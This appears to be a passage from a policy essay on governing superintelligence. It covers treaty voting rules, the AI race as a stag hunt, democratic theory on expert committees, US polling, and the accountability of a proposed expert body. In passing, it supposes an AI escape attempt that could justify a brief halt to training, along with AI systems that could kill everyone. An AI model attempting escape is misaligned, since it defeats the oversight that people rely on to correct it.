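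Pakistan, which held the conference's presidency in August 2026, defended its rules. The conference's president said that when passengers on a bus can't agree on a destination, the bus is not at fault, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly*. The conference had produced major treaties under the same rules, including the ban on chemical weapons, which it finished in 1992. Pakistan had itself used those rules for years to block talks on a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons.

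The president is right that a consensus rule doesn't prevent agreement when states want the same thing, but it does determine what happens when one of them disagrees. Voting usually allows a group to reach a decision, though some members may then refuse to take part. This happened with the test ban treaty, which was adopted by a vote but has never entered into force. 44 named states must ratify it first, and several of the states that mattered most have refused.

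The same consensus rule blocked a move toward a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Because the convention works by consensus, their opposition was enough to prevent negotiations from starting. On 21 November, the states instead gave a group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument" that may or may not be binding.

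Far more states wanted a treaty than opposed one. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up more than three-quarters of its members, enough to win under almost any voting rule.

Voting has overcome a determined objector elsewhere at the UN. In September 2024 Russia demanded a late change to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on global cooperation. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the change, and then adopted the pact without a vote. But General Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations, so states lose little by being outvoted there and accept that risk more readily than they would if the result were binding.

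### Voting under the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* does bind states that are outvoted. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. States first signed it on 16 September 1987, and nearly every state has since joined. If every member could veto changes, a treaty with that many members should hardly ever be able to change its rules.

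The members of the *Montreal Protocol* can change its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals without unanimity because they agreed on a voting rule in advance. Article 2 requires them to make every effort to reach consensus first, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Originally, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which protected the largest users. In 1990, an amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment program, replaced this condition with separate majorities among the developing countries covered by Article 5 and among all other members. This lets either group block a change without giving any single country a veto.

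A change made this way, called an adjustment, binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice, according to the clause quoted with *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. No parliament has to ratify it. The rule can help even without a vote, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain by holding out.

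The *Montreal Protocol* of 1987 started modestly, requiring members eventually to halve production and consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1986 levels. The members agreed on the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) in London in June 1990, and these took effect in March 1991. The new limits would end CFC use in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 the members brought that date forward to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1995 and 1997. By 2018 the ozone layer was healing, and it was expected to recover by around the middle of the century, according to a UN handbook (2018).

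So a very large membership doesn't have to cause gridlock or keep rules weak. The members base adjustments on experts' scientific, technical and economic assessments, but governments make the decision.

The comparison with disarmament isn't a clean test of voting rules, though, because some of the difference in results may come from the subject. CFCs were mainly used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, only a few companies made most of them, and substitutes became available. Weapons affect a state's survival, which Ebo and Prizeman say is why states have insisted on consensus in disarmament. Governments that expect superintelligence to determine who wins wars will probably treat it more like weapons than like CFCs.

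Under the protocol's voting rule, countries can tighten controls only on chemicals the treaty already lists. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. If an AI treaty had the same design, countries could vote to shorten or lengthen a waiting period, but a rule on a danger the treaty did not list might bind only the countries that ratified it.

A government that wouldn't accept being outvoted would hardly accept orders from a committee in which it had no vote. To bind every state, a single expert body would need a founding treaty, which any state could refuse to join. The gridlock the body was meant to avoid would then arise over whether to create it. Its supporters can answer that states would need to agree only once, as they did in Montreal, and the committee could then act in days. This is an advantage, but a voting treaty would offer most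 of it too.

### Breadth, depth and weak compromises

The other half of the complaint is that when wide participation does produce agreements, they are weak. The autonomous weapons talks are an example. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text through the last days of the conference. The majority began with a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By late Friday night, this had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" because of Russia's objections, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

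Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold called it a lowest-common-denominator outcome. Most participants wanted a stronger text but gave that up to satisfy the two states whose agreement they needed, so the large number of participants didn't weaken the result.

There is a trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it demands of them. When everyone must agree, adding a country can never make the rule stricter. Suppose five countries are considering a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one, and the longest waits they would accept are 14, 30, 60, 60 and 90 days. If all five have to agree, the wait can be no longer than 14 days. Without the most reluctant country it can be 30 days, and without the two most reluctant it can be 60.

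Under majority rule, the same five countries could adopt a 60-day wait for all five, because three of them would accept it. Voting avoids the trade-off as long as the two outvoted countries obey. If they would rather leave, the countries must again choose between a short wait for everyone and a longer one for a few. For AI, it also matters which countries are left out, not just how many. If the country that accepts only 14 days has the most advanced developer, a 60-day wait for the other four restrains only the companies that are behind.

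States can also reduce the trade-off by setting different requirements for different members. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, so it could set strict limits without driving poorer countries away. It also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join.

Another approach is to start with a small group of willing countries. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, call for an international AI agency in which every country can eventually take part, but they write that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis" (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). They would begin with a coalition of countries such as Britain, India, Japan and Singapore, without waiting for the United States or China. Their agency would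 gather evidence, support common testing standards and help governments regulate, but it would not license every model. A coalition could do that work well without the United States and China, but it could not stop a training run in either country. It would have to persuade them to join before it could set the most important precautions.

Starting small and tightening later takes time, too. The Montreal Protocol's first adjustments took effect three and a half years after it was signed. With a voting procedure in place, those adjustments, agreed in London, took a little over eight months to come into force. If AI able to replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects without a deliberate slowdown, even eight months could be too long to wait in an emergency. Giving a few people the power to order a short halt, subject to a later vote, would handle such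 an emergency better than a slower treaty or a permanent committee.

### The AI race as a stag hunt

This all assumes that somebody has to make the developers and their governments comply. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) think the greater problem may be trust. They want to give each party good reason to believe that the others are slowing down too, rather than put AI under one central power.

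Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them for days, only if they all stay at their posts. Any one of them could instead run after a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag would escape. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and chases the hare only for fear that someone else will. The stag represents an AI frontier that moves slowly enough to make safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

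An invented example shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of ten developers, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. A developer should then slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that the other nine all will. If it trusts each of them 95%, the chance that all nine slow down is only 63%, so it races, even though every developer would be better off if all of them slowed down. If inspections raise its trust in each of the others to 99%, the chance rises to 91% and it slows down without being forced to.

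Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma instead, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 5, a developer would race even if it were sure the others would keep their word. Inspections would then be useless without a penalty for racing.

Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between countries. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China will win if they slow down, so easing the race between countries would remove the companies' best excuse. Landemore and Tang say a solution needs verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could do some of the verifying. But evaluators engaged by the companies, who judge them by risk thresholds the companies wrote, can't reassure a rival company,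 let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang would bring in a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

The game that describes AI development depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. A company that thinks everyone may die if it races has good reason to prefer a shared slowdown. A government that considers the danger negligible and expects lasting military dominance from being first would rather race, and proof that its rivals had stopped would encourage it. Within hours of Amodei's first essay, several heads of AI companies spoke as if they were in a stag hunt, while Washington called the danger a hoax. Assurance might therefore work between companies sooner than between countries, and some governments may need the kind of pressure that the Montreal Protocol put on states outside it.

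Even if developers trust each other, somebody has to decide whether a shared slowdown means waiting 14 days or 90, and the stag hunt model doesn't determine which. A developer that trusted the inspections could keep to a pace set by governments, experts or citizens, as long as it expected the other developers to do the same.

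## Whether experts have the right to decide for everyone

A committee has legitimacy if it has the right to make decisions that other people ought to accept. It would not gain that right just because developers trusted its inspections and obeyed it, or because the pace it set was correct. A kidnapper can make people obey, and a stranger on a train can be correct about how someone should invest their savings, but neither has the right to decide for other people.

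The closest earlier treatment of this problem is Robert Dahl's book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Dahl had worried about it since at least 1953, when he wrote in an essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), that secrecy over atomic energy had given a few people control of decisions that probably affected more people than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian leader. According to Schaefer's review of the book, *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1986), by 1985 Dahl thought guardianship had replaced democracy in practice, because the public knew so little about nuclear weapons that it had to leave the decisions to specialists.

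### Dahl's case for guardianship

In *Las armas nucleares*, a book extract he gave as a lecture in Chile during the military dictatorship, Dahl (1985) begins with the case for letting experts decide, which he opposes. On this view, governing well takes moral knowledge of what is good for the public, instrumental knowledge of how the world works and what a policy would do, and what Dahl calls virtue, the ability and will to pursue the public good. Few people have all three for a subject as hard as nuclear strategy. If today's experts lack any of them, a society could find and train people who have them all.

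The guardians would only have to be good enough by human standards, not perfect. Dictators have often used guardianship as an excuse, but Dahl thought this no reason to dismiss it, since democratic ideas would also look poor by the same harsh standard. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he also had a defender of guardianship argue that democrats already accept that competence matters, because they don't let children vote for lack of it. On this argument, democrats and defenders of guardianship disagree only about who is competent enough.

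This argument seems to apply to superintelligence at least as well as to nuclear weapons, because a mistake could kill everyone and few people can follow the technical evidence.

### Dahl's objections

Dahl first objects that the hardest decisions about nuclear weapons are moral. If Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, a general could say what a return strike would hit, but not whether killing millions of Soviet civilians would serve any purpose except revenge. Dahl sees no reason to think the people who made nuclear policy were specially qualified to answer that question, and thinks their training might even have dulled their moral sense. Some avoided such subjects altogether. Dahl quotes the military analyst Paul Bracken, who knew of no study of how a nuclear war in Europe could be ended.

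A defender of guardianship can answer that these officials were not true guardians, and that a better committee would include people trained in ethics, as the AI committee would. Dahl replies that no single science combines moral and instrumental knowledge. He suggests testing anyone who claims to have mastered such a science by having them explain their policies in a dozen fields and having experts in each field examine the answers.

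Dahl also thought specialists relied on assumptions that were not technical. The United States had put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics with no special theory correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl wrote, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile. As late as 1982, the American center responsible for warning of a nuclear attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

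These examples show that experts blunder, but not that the public would have done better. Dahl cites a review which found that expertise added little to the accuracy of forecasts in many fields. Experts did far better than educated members of the public in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is some evidence against this. Dahl's moral objection has held up better than his argument about forecasting.

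Another of Dahl's examples combines the two kinds of judgment. One strategy has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost all Americans. A second strategy is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. If the chance of war is 5% under the first strategy and 20% under the second (invented figures), the average number of deaths is the same. Experts could estimate the percentages, but Dahl denies that there can be an expert answer to whether a smaller chance of killing almost everyone is worse than a larger chance of killing a quarter.

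Guardians might also know what is good for the public but not pursue it. Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from harm by others only as far as they can protect themselves. When France tested nuclear weapons in Polynesia, for example, secrecy made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radioactive poisoning, according to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*.

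### Whether delegation is the same thing

Supporters of an expert body can reply that elected governments already leave many decisions to people nobody elected. The FDA approves drugs, and appointed judges send people to prison.

Dahl answers that guardians would not hold delegated authority, because people who delegate a decision can take it back when they want to. People ruled by guardians would have given up their authority permanently, and could recover it only by revolution.

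If a legislature, or the states that had signed its founding treaty, could overrule or abolish the AI committee, the committee's authority would be delegated and the comparison with the FDA would hold. But its decisions would then bind governments only until they objected, so the reply justifies a weaker body than the committee's supporters want.

The power to take back authority is also less useful when a decision is irreversible. A legislature could abolish the committee the day after the committee approved a fatal training run, but by then it might be too late. It might also be too late to undo the harm if the legislature had approved the run itself.

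Dahl's final argument compares the best and worst of each system. He thought that a flawed democracy is a misfortune but a flawed authoritarian regime is abominable, so a cautious person should choose democracy. He also thought an ideal democracy is better than ideal guardianship, because everyone in it is free to help make the laws. People who govern themselves learn from their mistakes.

Some of this applies poorly to AI. A committee that ruled only on AI would not be a dictatorship, although a power to inspect computers and stop research everywhere could grow into something like one. People also can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. The freedom to help make the laws is a different kind of reason because it would count against the committee even if its members were wise and honest. Later philosophers have developed this idea.

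### Estlund on experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund grants in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this puts them in charge. A doctor might know exactly what her neighbor should eat, but she has no right to empty his fridge. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy.

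Applied to the committee, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The committee's decisions would bind people who disagree with them.
2. Nobody has authority over others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.
3. Reasonable people disagree about who has the wisdom to decide for everyone.
4. So the committee's wisdom, even if real, does not give it authority.

The third premise is more convincing for some of the committee's work than for the rest. Almost everyone could accept that METR's staff are better than most people at measuring how fast a model improves, but they could hardly agree on who can best judge how many deaths a delay is worth. Estlund's argument therefore leaves room for experts to assess risks but makes it hard to justify letting them set the safety standard.

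A critic can question Estlund's use of "reasonable" (his own term is "qualified"). If someone who dismisses the risk of extinction counts as unreasonable, the committee doesn't need to justify itself to that person. But somebody has to decide which views count, and a committee that decided this for itself could dismiss every objection to its own authority. Majority rule needs a justification too. Estlund argues that giving everyone an equal vote doesn't rank anyone's judgment above anyone else's, and that democratic procedures tend to do better than chance, but somebody might reasonably reject that as well.

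The most natural reply to Estlund is that emergencies justify exceptions, and one of his own examples supports it. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. The passenger never agreed to take her orders, but it would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway.

But her authority depends on the circumstances. Anyone can see that people are hurt and there is no time for discussion, and her authority ends when the ambulances arrive. An order to halt a training run for a few weeks while investigators examine an escape attempt could meet similar conditions. A permanent committee that set the pace of AI for decades could not meet them, and people disagree about whether AI is an emergency at all.

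The Loop denies that the gravity of a decision is itself a reason to take it away from the public. Starting a nuclear war may be the most consequential thing a state can do, and anyone who cares about democracy can't exempt that decision from democratic control. This doesn't fully answer the point about time, since a missile attack may leave only minutes to respond. But voters and legislatures can decide years in advance who may act in those minutes and what that person may do. They could do the same for emergency halts to AI training.

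### Lafont on blind deference

A committee might partly avoid Estlund's objection if it were so reliable that most people were happy to follow it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that this would still be a loss. Her argument, applied to AI, has these steps.

1. In a democracy, citizens must be able to see the laws they obey as laws they could endorse, and to challenge the ones they could not.
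2. If the committee has the last word, citizens have to obey it whether or not its reasons would convince them.
3. They would then be deferring blindly.
4. So giving the committee the last word is incompatible with self-government, even if it decides well.

Deference isn't blind when people can withdraw it. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice can ask for another opinion or refuse the operation. Voters who leave a subject to their representatives can remove them if the results are bad. Lafont objects to deference without that option, so she also opposes giving binding power to a citizens' assembly. People outside the assembly would have to obey a few hundred strangers without having heard the same evidence.

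She also worries, on practical grounds, that a society can't be governed much better than its citizens are willing to accept, because most policies need their cooperation. A vaccination campaign, for example, needs millions of people to turn up. AI precautions depend less on public cooperation, because only a few companies and chip suppliers would have to follow them. But voters who had never been persuaded could still elect a government that withdrew from the arrangement.

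One objection to Lafont is that a majority's mistake could kill everyone. If 60% of people voted to build a system that then killed everyone, the other 40% would die too, and it is hard to believe that losing the vote would have taken away their claim not to be killed.

That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a majority may do as it likes, but Lafont rejects that view and defends the right of individuals to challenge laws in court, even ones that most people support. The reply also applies to the committee, since a majority of its nine experts might approve the fatal system. It therefore supports letting more institutions refuse a dangerous project rather than letting the committee permit one.

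Most Americans are also not calling for faster AI development at present. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording.

### Those whom the decision affects

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl stated the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. A decision about superintelligence could end or transform everyone's life, so on this principle everyone should have a say in it.

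Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, similarly object that a few people at a few companies are choosing to build artificial general intelligence, and that no company's board can represent everyone whose life it would change. They want democratic publics to decide first whether they want such systems at all, whereas most people debating rules for AI assume that somebody will build them and discuss how to limit the harm. They point out that societies have held back human cloning, so a technology doesn't have to arrive just because it is possible.

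Their argument against the companies also applies to the committee. Nine experts would be more impartial than a company's board, but they wouldn't represent the world's people any better.

Dahl's version of the principle, however, covers too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who each propose to the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it. An AI company might likewise argue that the people affected by its research should not get a vote on it. But the rejected men lose nothing they had a right to, whereas people killed by an AI system would lose their lives.

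If people should have a say only in decisions that might take away something they have a right to, everyone could still claim a say in whether to risk extinction. It is less clear that a dying patient could claim a say in whether to delay a cure that doesn't exist yet. Someone who thinks the patient's claim is just as strong needs a broader principle, and then has to explain why that principle doesn't give the four men a say too.

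Supporters of the committee also reply that most of the people affected may not have been born yet. Future people have no vote under either system, and voters may care more about next year than about the next century. Philosophers on a committee could at least speak for future generations.

Experts could speak for future people, but giving them that authority is dangerous. If there may be a trillion future people, and each counts as much as a living person, they outnumber the living by 125 to one. Anyone who could cast their votes would hold 99% of the total and could overrule everyone alive. No future person could ever complain that the representative had got it wrong. A legislature can give future people a voice without giving anyone that much power. For example, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise and criticize public bodies but cannot overrule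 them.

### Who defines existential risk

Many of the committee's members would probably come from the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group had shaped that field around its own values. Many of the field's leading ideas came from people who hoped technology would transform humanity, wanted to maximize total well-being, and gave great weight to the far future. Most people do not share that combination of views.

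Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of existential risk covers both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. By this definition, it could be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived comfortably for a million years but never developed much further. A committee told to prevent existential risks might therefore conclude that a permanent ban on superintelligence was one of them. Anyone who thought that a safe and modest future would be perfectly good would be overruled by the definition before the committee first met.

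Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to keep the study of how humanity might die out separate from the question of which futures are worth having. They also wanted many more kinds of people to help judge the risks.

Their critics can answer that an unrepresentative group may still be right. The few people who studied the climate before most of the public had heard of global warming were right that it was real. Nearly everyone also counts human extinction as a disaster, whatever they think about unrealized potential. These are good defenses of the field's warnings about extinction, but they don't give the field the right to decide what else the committee should try to prevent, or how much people should give up for it.

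### Which public

If the public should decide, somebody has to say which public, because there is no worldwide electorate. Americans could vote on what American companies do, but they make up only about 4% of the world's population.

A vote by states would include nearly everyone but give individuals very unequal say. In the UN General Assembly, India has one vote for its 1.45 billion people, and Tuvalu has one for about 10,000. The 97 smallest of the 193 members could outvote the other 96, although only about one person in thirty lives in those 97.

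Weighting each state's vote by its population would remove that inequality and create another. If each government cast all its people's votes as a block, the governments of the seven most populous countries could outvote the rest of the world. One of these is the Chinese government, which China's people did not choose in a competitive election.

In 1946, the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise between giving every state equal weight and weighting states by population. He showed that if people vote independently, and each is as likely to vote one way as the other, a person's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the country's population. A voter in a country with four times as many people has half the chance. To give individuals equal influence, a state's weight should therefore rise with the square root of its population. India would have about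 380 times Tuvalu's weight, compared with 145,000 times if weight were proportional to population. But real voters don't fit Penrose's assumptions because they follow parties and neighbors, and the rule can't help people whose government ignores them.

A vote can't settle whether experts have the right to decide for everyone, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the affected-interests principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything if taken seriously. That is absurd for most decisions, but it may be correct for superintelligence, which could affect everyone.

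Leaving the decision to experts would not avoid the dispute over who should decide, because somebody would have to appoint them, and people would disagree about who that should be. A supporter of the committee might argue that experts have as good a claim as anyone if every possible public is flawed, but some of these flaws are worse than others. A vote by states gives an Indian citizen far too little influence, but she would have none over a committee that answers to no state.

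### Whom Americans say they trust

Polls can show whom people want to decide, at least in the United States. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) included experts or scientific organizations among the choices. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026) offered governments, private firms and partnerships, but no body of experts. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave a choice between the government and the companies. The Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* asked separately about writing rules and testing models.

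| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Americans | Which three would you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organization 21%, none 17% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
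| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should the government or companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | In order: international scientific organizations, national regulators, independent scientific organizations, the companies developing it |
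| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 adults | Who would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" came first; partnerships led the other answers |
| Vigers and Lall | Adults, nationally representative | Who should create the rules? | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company 16% |
| Vigers and Lall | The same | Who should test AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |

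The table shortens some of the questions. Navigator described its experts as "outside the government and artificial intelligence industry" and compared the new agency to the FDA. Its surveys earlier in 2026 each reached about 1,000 registered voters, according to Navigator Research's *Navigator Update* (2026).

Public support for experts is strongest when their job is to test AI systems. Gallup's respondents wanted experts to do the testing, but a small majority wanted the government to make the rules, which is close to the division between assessing a risk and setting a standard. Experts also had strong support on the larger question of whether to develop advanced AI at all, where the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that around half of respondents favored one of two kinds of scientific organization.

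Part of the experts' appeal may be that they are not politicians. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. People who answer "independent experts" may mean that they want someone honest and impartial, not that they want nine technologists and philosophers to overrule Congress.

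Survey results also depend on the choices offered. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a survey of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a group that the politician Alex Bores had launched. Voters of both parties agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people would side with the billionaires, and far fewer might have chosen the public if the alternative had been independent experts.

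### Why a poll authorizes nobody

Even if 80% of Americans named independent experts, the committee would not have acquired the right to decide for everyone. No question in the table asked whether people would accept a ruling they thought was wrong, and their answers committed them to nothing. People could answer without hearing the case against, and they could not withdraw their answers when the committee did something they disliked. The 20% who disagreed would have had no campaign in which to change anyone's mind, and people outside the United States would not have been asked.

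Many respondents had not made up their minds, either. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Sargent and colleagues think many people who chose "none of the above" in their survey had not yet formed a clear preference.

Revel and Pénigaud compare representations of public opinion to a compass, which helps people find a direction but does not fix their route. They think these representations should inform decisions but never bind anyone, and warn against using them to justify decisions already made. A committee that cited a poll as its mandate would be doing that. Lazar and Pascal add that asking people for their views doesn't give them control, because whoever asks decides which subjects are open to discussion.

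Polls are still useful for designing an institution. Sargent and colleagues argue that the public may resist a body it distrusts, even if that body is technically sound. But their argument is about whether people would obey the body, and a body can be popular without having any right to rule.

Some campaigners would make public support a formal condition for developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reproduces a statement calling for a ban on its development until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Under that rule, neither experts nor the public could approve superintelligence alone. The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or which country's public has to give it.

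## Whether a single expert body could be held to account

Even if everyone agreed to let a single expert body set the precautions, they would want to be able to check whether it was doing the job well, and to stop it if it wasn't. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as the right of some people to hold a decision-maker to a standard, judge whether it has met that standard, and impose a sanction if it hasn't. To do this, those people need information about what the decision-maker did.

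Suppose the committee lets a company finish training a model that speeds up the company's own research. To hold the committee to account, other people would need a rule that the approval might have broken, such as a ban on models whose work the company's staff can no longer follow. They would also need the evidence the committee saw, or they would be guessing whether it had made a mistake. Somebody would need the authority to rule that it had, and its members would have to face a penalty, such as dismissal by a parliament, because otherwise outsiders could only complain.

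Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which stop an action beforehand by requiring someone else's agreement. The US president's veto is a check. Impeachment is a form of accountability, which always operates after the fact, although fear of a sanction can change what people do earlier.

Holding an expert body to account for its results has a serious limit, because nobody would be left to punish it after a fatal mistake. If it halts a harmless model, however, the company and its investors will complain at once, and the body won't be able to prove that it prevented anything. A body judged only by results would therefore have more reason to fear halting a model than approving one. It would be better to judge how the members reached their decision, for example whether they applied their published test and recorded their doubts, because others can check that before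 anyone knows how the decision turned out.

### What could reach a worldwide committee

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Few of them would have much effect on a committee whose decisions were final everywhere.

| Mechanism | How it works elsewhere | Whether it would reach the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A superior dismisses or demotes a subordinate | It would reach the staff, but the members would have no superior |
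| Supervisory | States restrain an international organization or remove its head | Only if the founding treaty let states overrule or remove members |
| Fiscal | Funders cut the budget | Yes, unless the committee had its own income |
| Legal | A court limits an official's powers or punishes a crime | Only if the treaty gave a court that power, since national courts usually can't try international organizations |
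| Market | Investors or customers go elsewhere | No, because developers could not choose another regulator |
| Peer | Similar organizations withdraw their support | Hardly, because there would be no similar organization |
| Public reputation | People think less of the decision-maker | Yes, if it published its reasons |

The expert body's members would mainly have to worry about their budget and reputation. A treaty could let states supervise the body, but then the body would no longer make the final decisions.

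The committee is hard to control because international organizations answer to the states that gave them power rather than to the people their decisions affect. Being international does not in itself make them unaccountable. Grant and Keohane argue that organizations such as the World Bank are in many respects more accountable than powerful states, because states created them, pay for them and control their boards. Joseph Stiglitz, the Bank's chief economist, had to resign after he severely antagonized the US government. That might count as accountability to a state, but it would not help a farmer whose land a Bank-funded dam was going to flood.

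An AI committee could end up in the same position. The United States and China would probably pay much of its budget, and both want their own frontier developers to succeed. They could threaten to withhold the money if the committee halted one of those developers. A patient in a small country who is waiting for a cure would have no such leverage.

### Who would appoint the members

The choice of experts could largely determine what the committee permits, so governments might choose people who would protect their own countries' companies. If the members chose their own successors, governments would have less influence, but one school of thought could stay in control for decades. Scientific academies could choose the experts, since they know the candidates best, but academies also elect their own members.

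OpenAI and Microsoft have already planned an expert panel for a related question, whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the answer, so OpenAI could have cost Microsoft a lot of money by declaring that it had. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration. The companies did not say in the announcement who would choose the experts.

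The panel seems to have lasted six months. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that in February 2026 the companies said their process for deciding whether AGI existed had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that does not mention the panel. Microsoft's license now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. Neither company has said so outright, but a panel would have little left to decide if the payments and the license no longer depend on AGI.

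The two companies could drop the panel because they had created it by contract, and nobody else had a say. It was also much weaker than a safety committee would have to be. It could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it would never have reviewed a company that was quietly training a model to speed up its own research. The definition of AGI also suited the contract more than the public. As Willison recounts, The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had earlier agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That threshold doesn't measure danger, since a model could be dangerous long before reaching it or reach it and be harmless.

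### Who could dismiss them

Members of an expert body can ignore criticism if nobody can dismiss them, but a government that can dismiss them whenever it likes may make them hesitate to halt a project it favors. For ninety years the United States had a compromise for many of its expert agencies. The president appointed their heads but could remove them only for a good reason, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

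The Supreme Court rejected this compromise on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect the commissioners from dismissal at will, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case that had allowed such protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar agencies at will.

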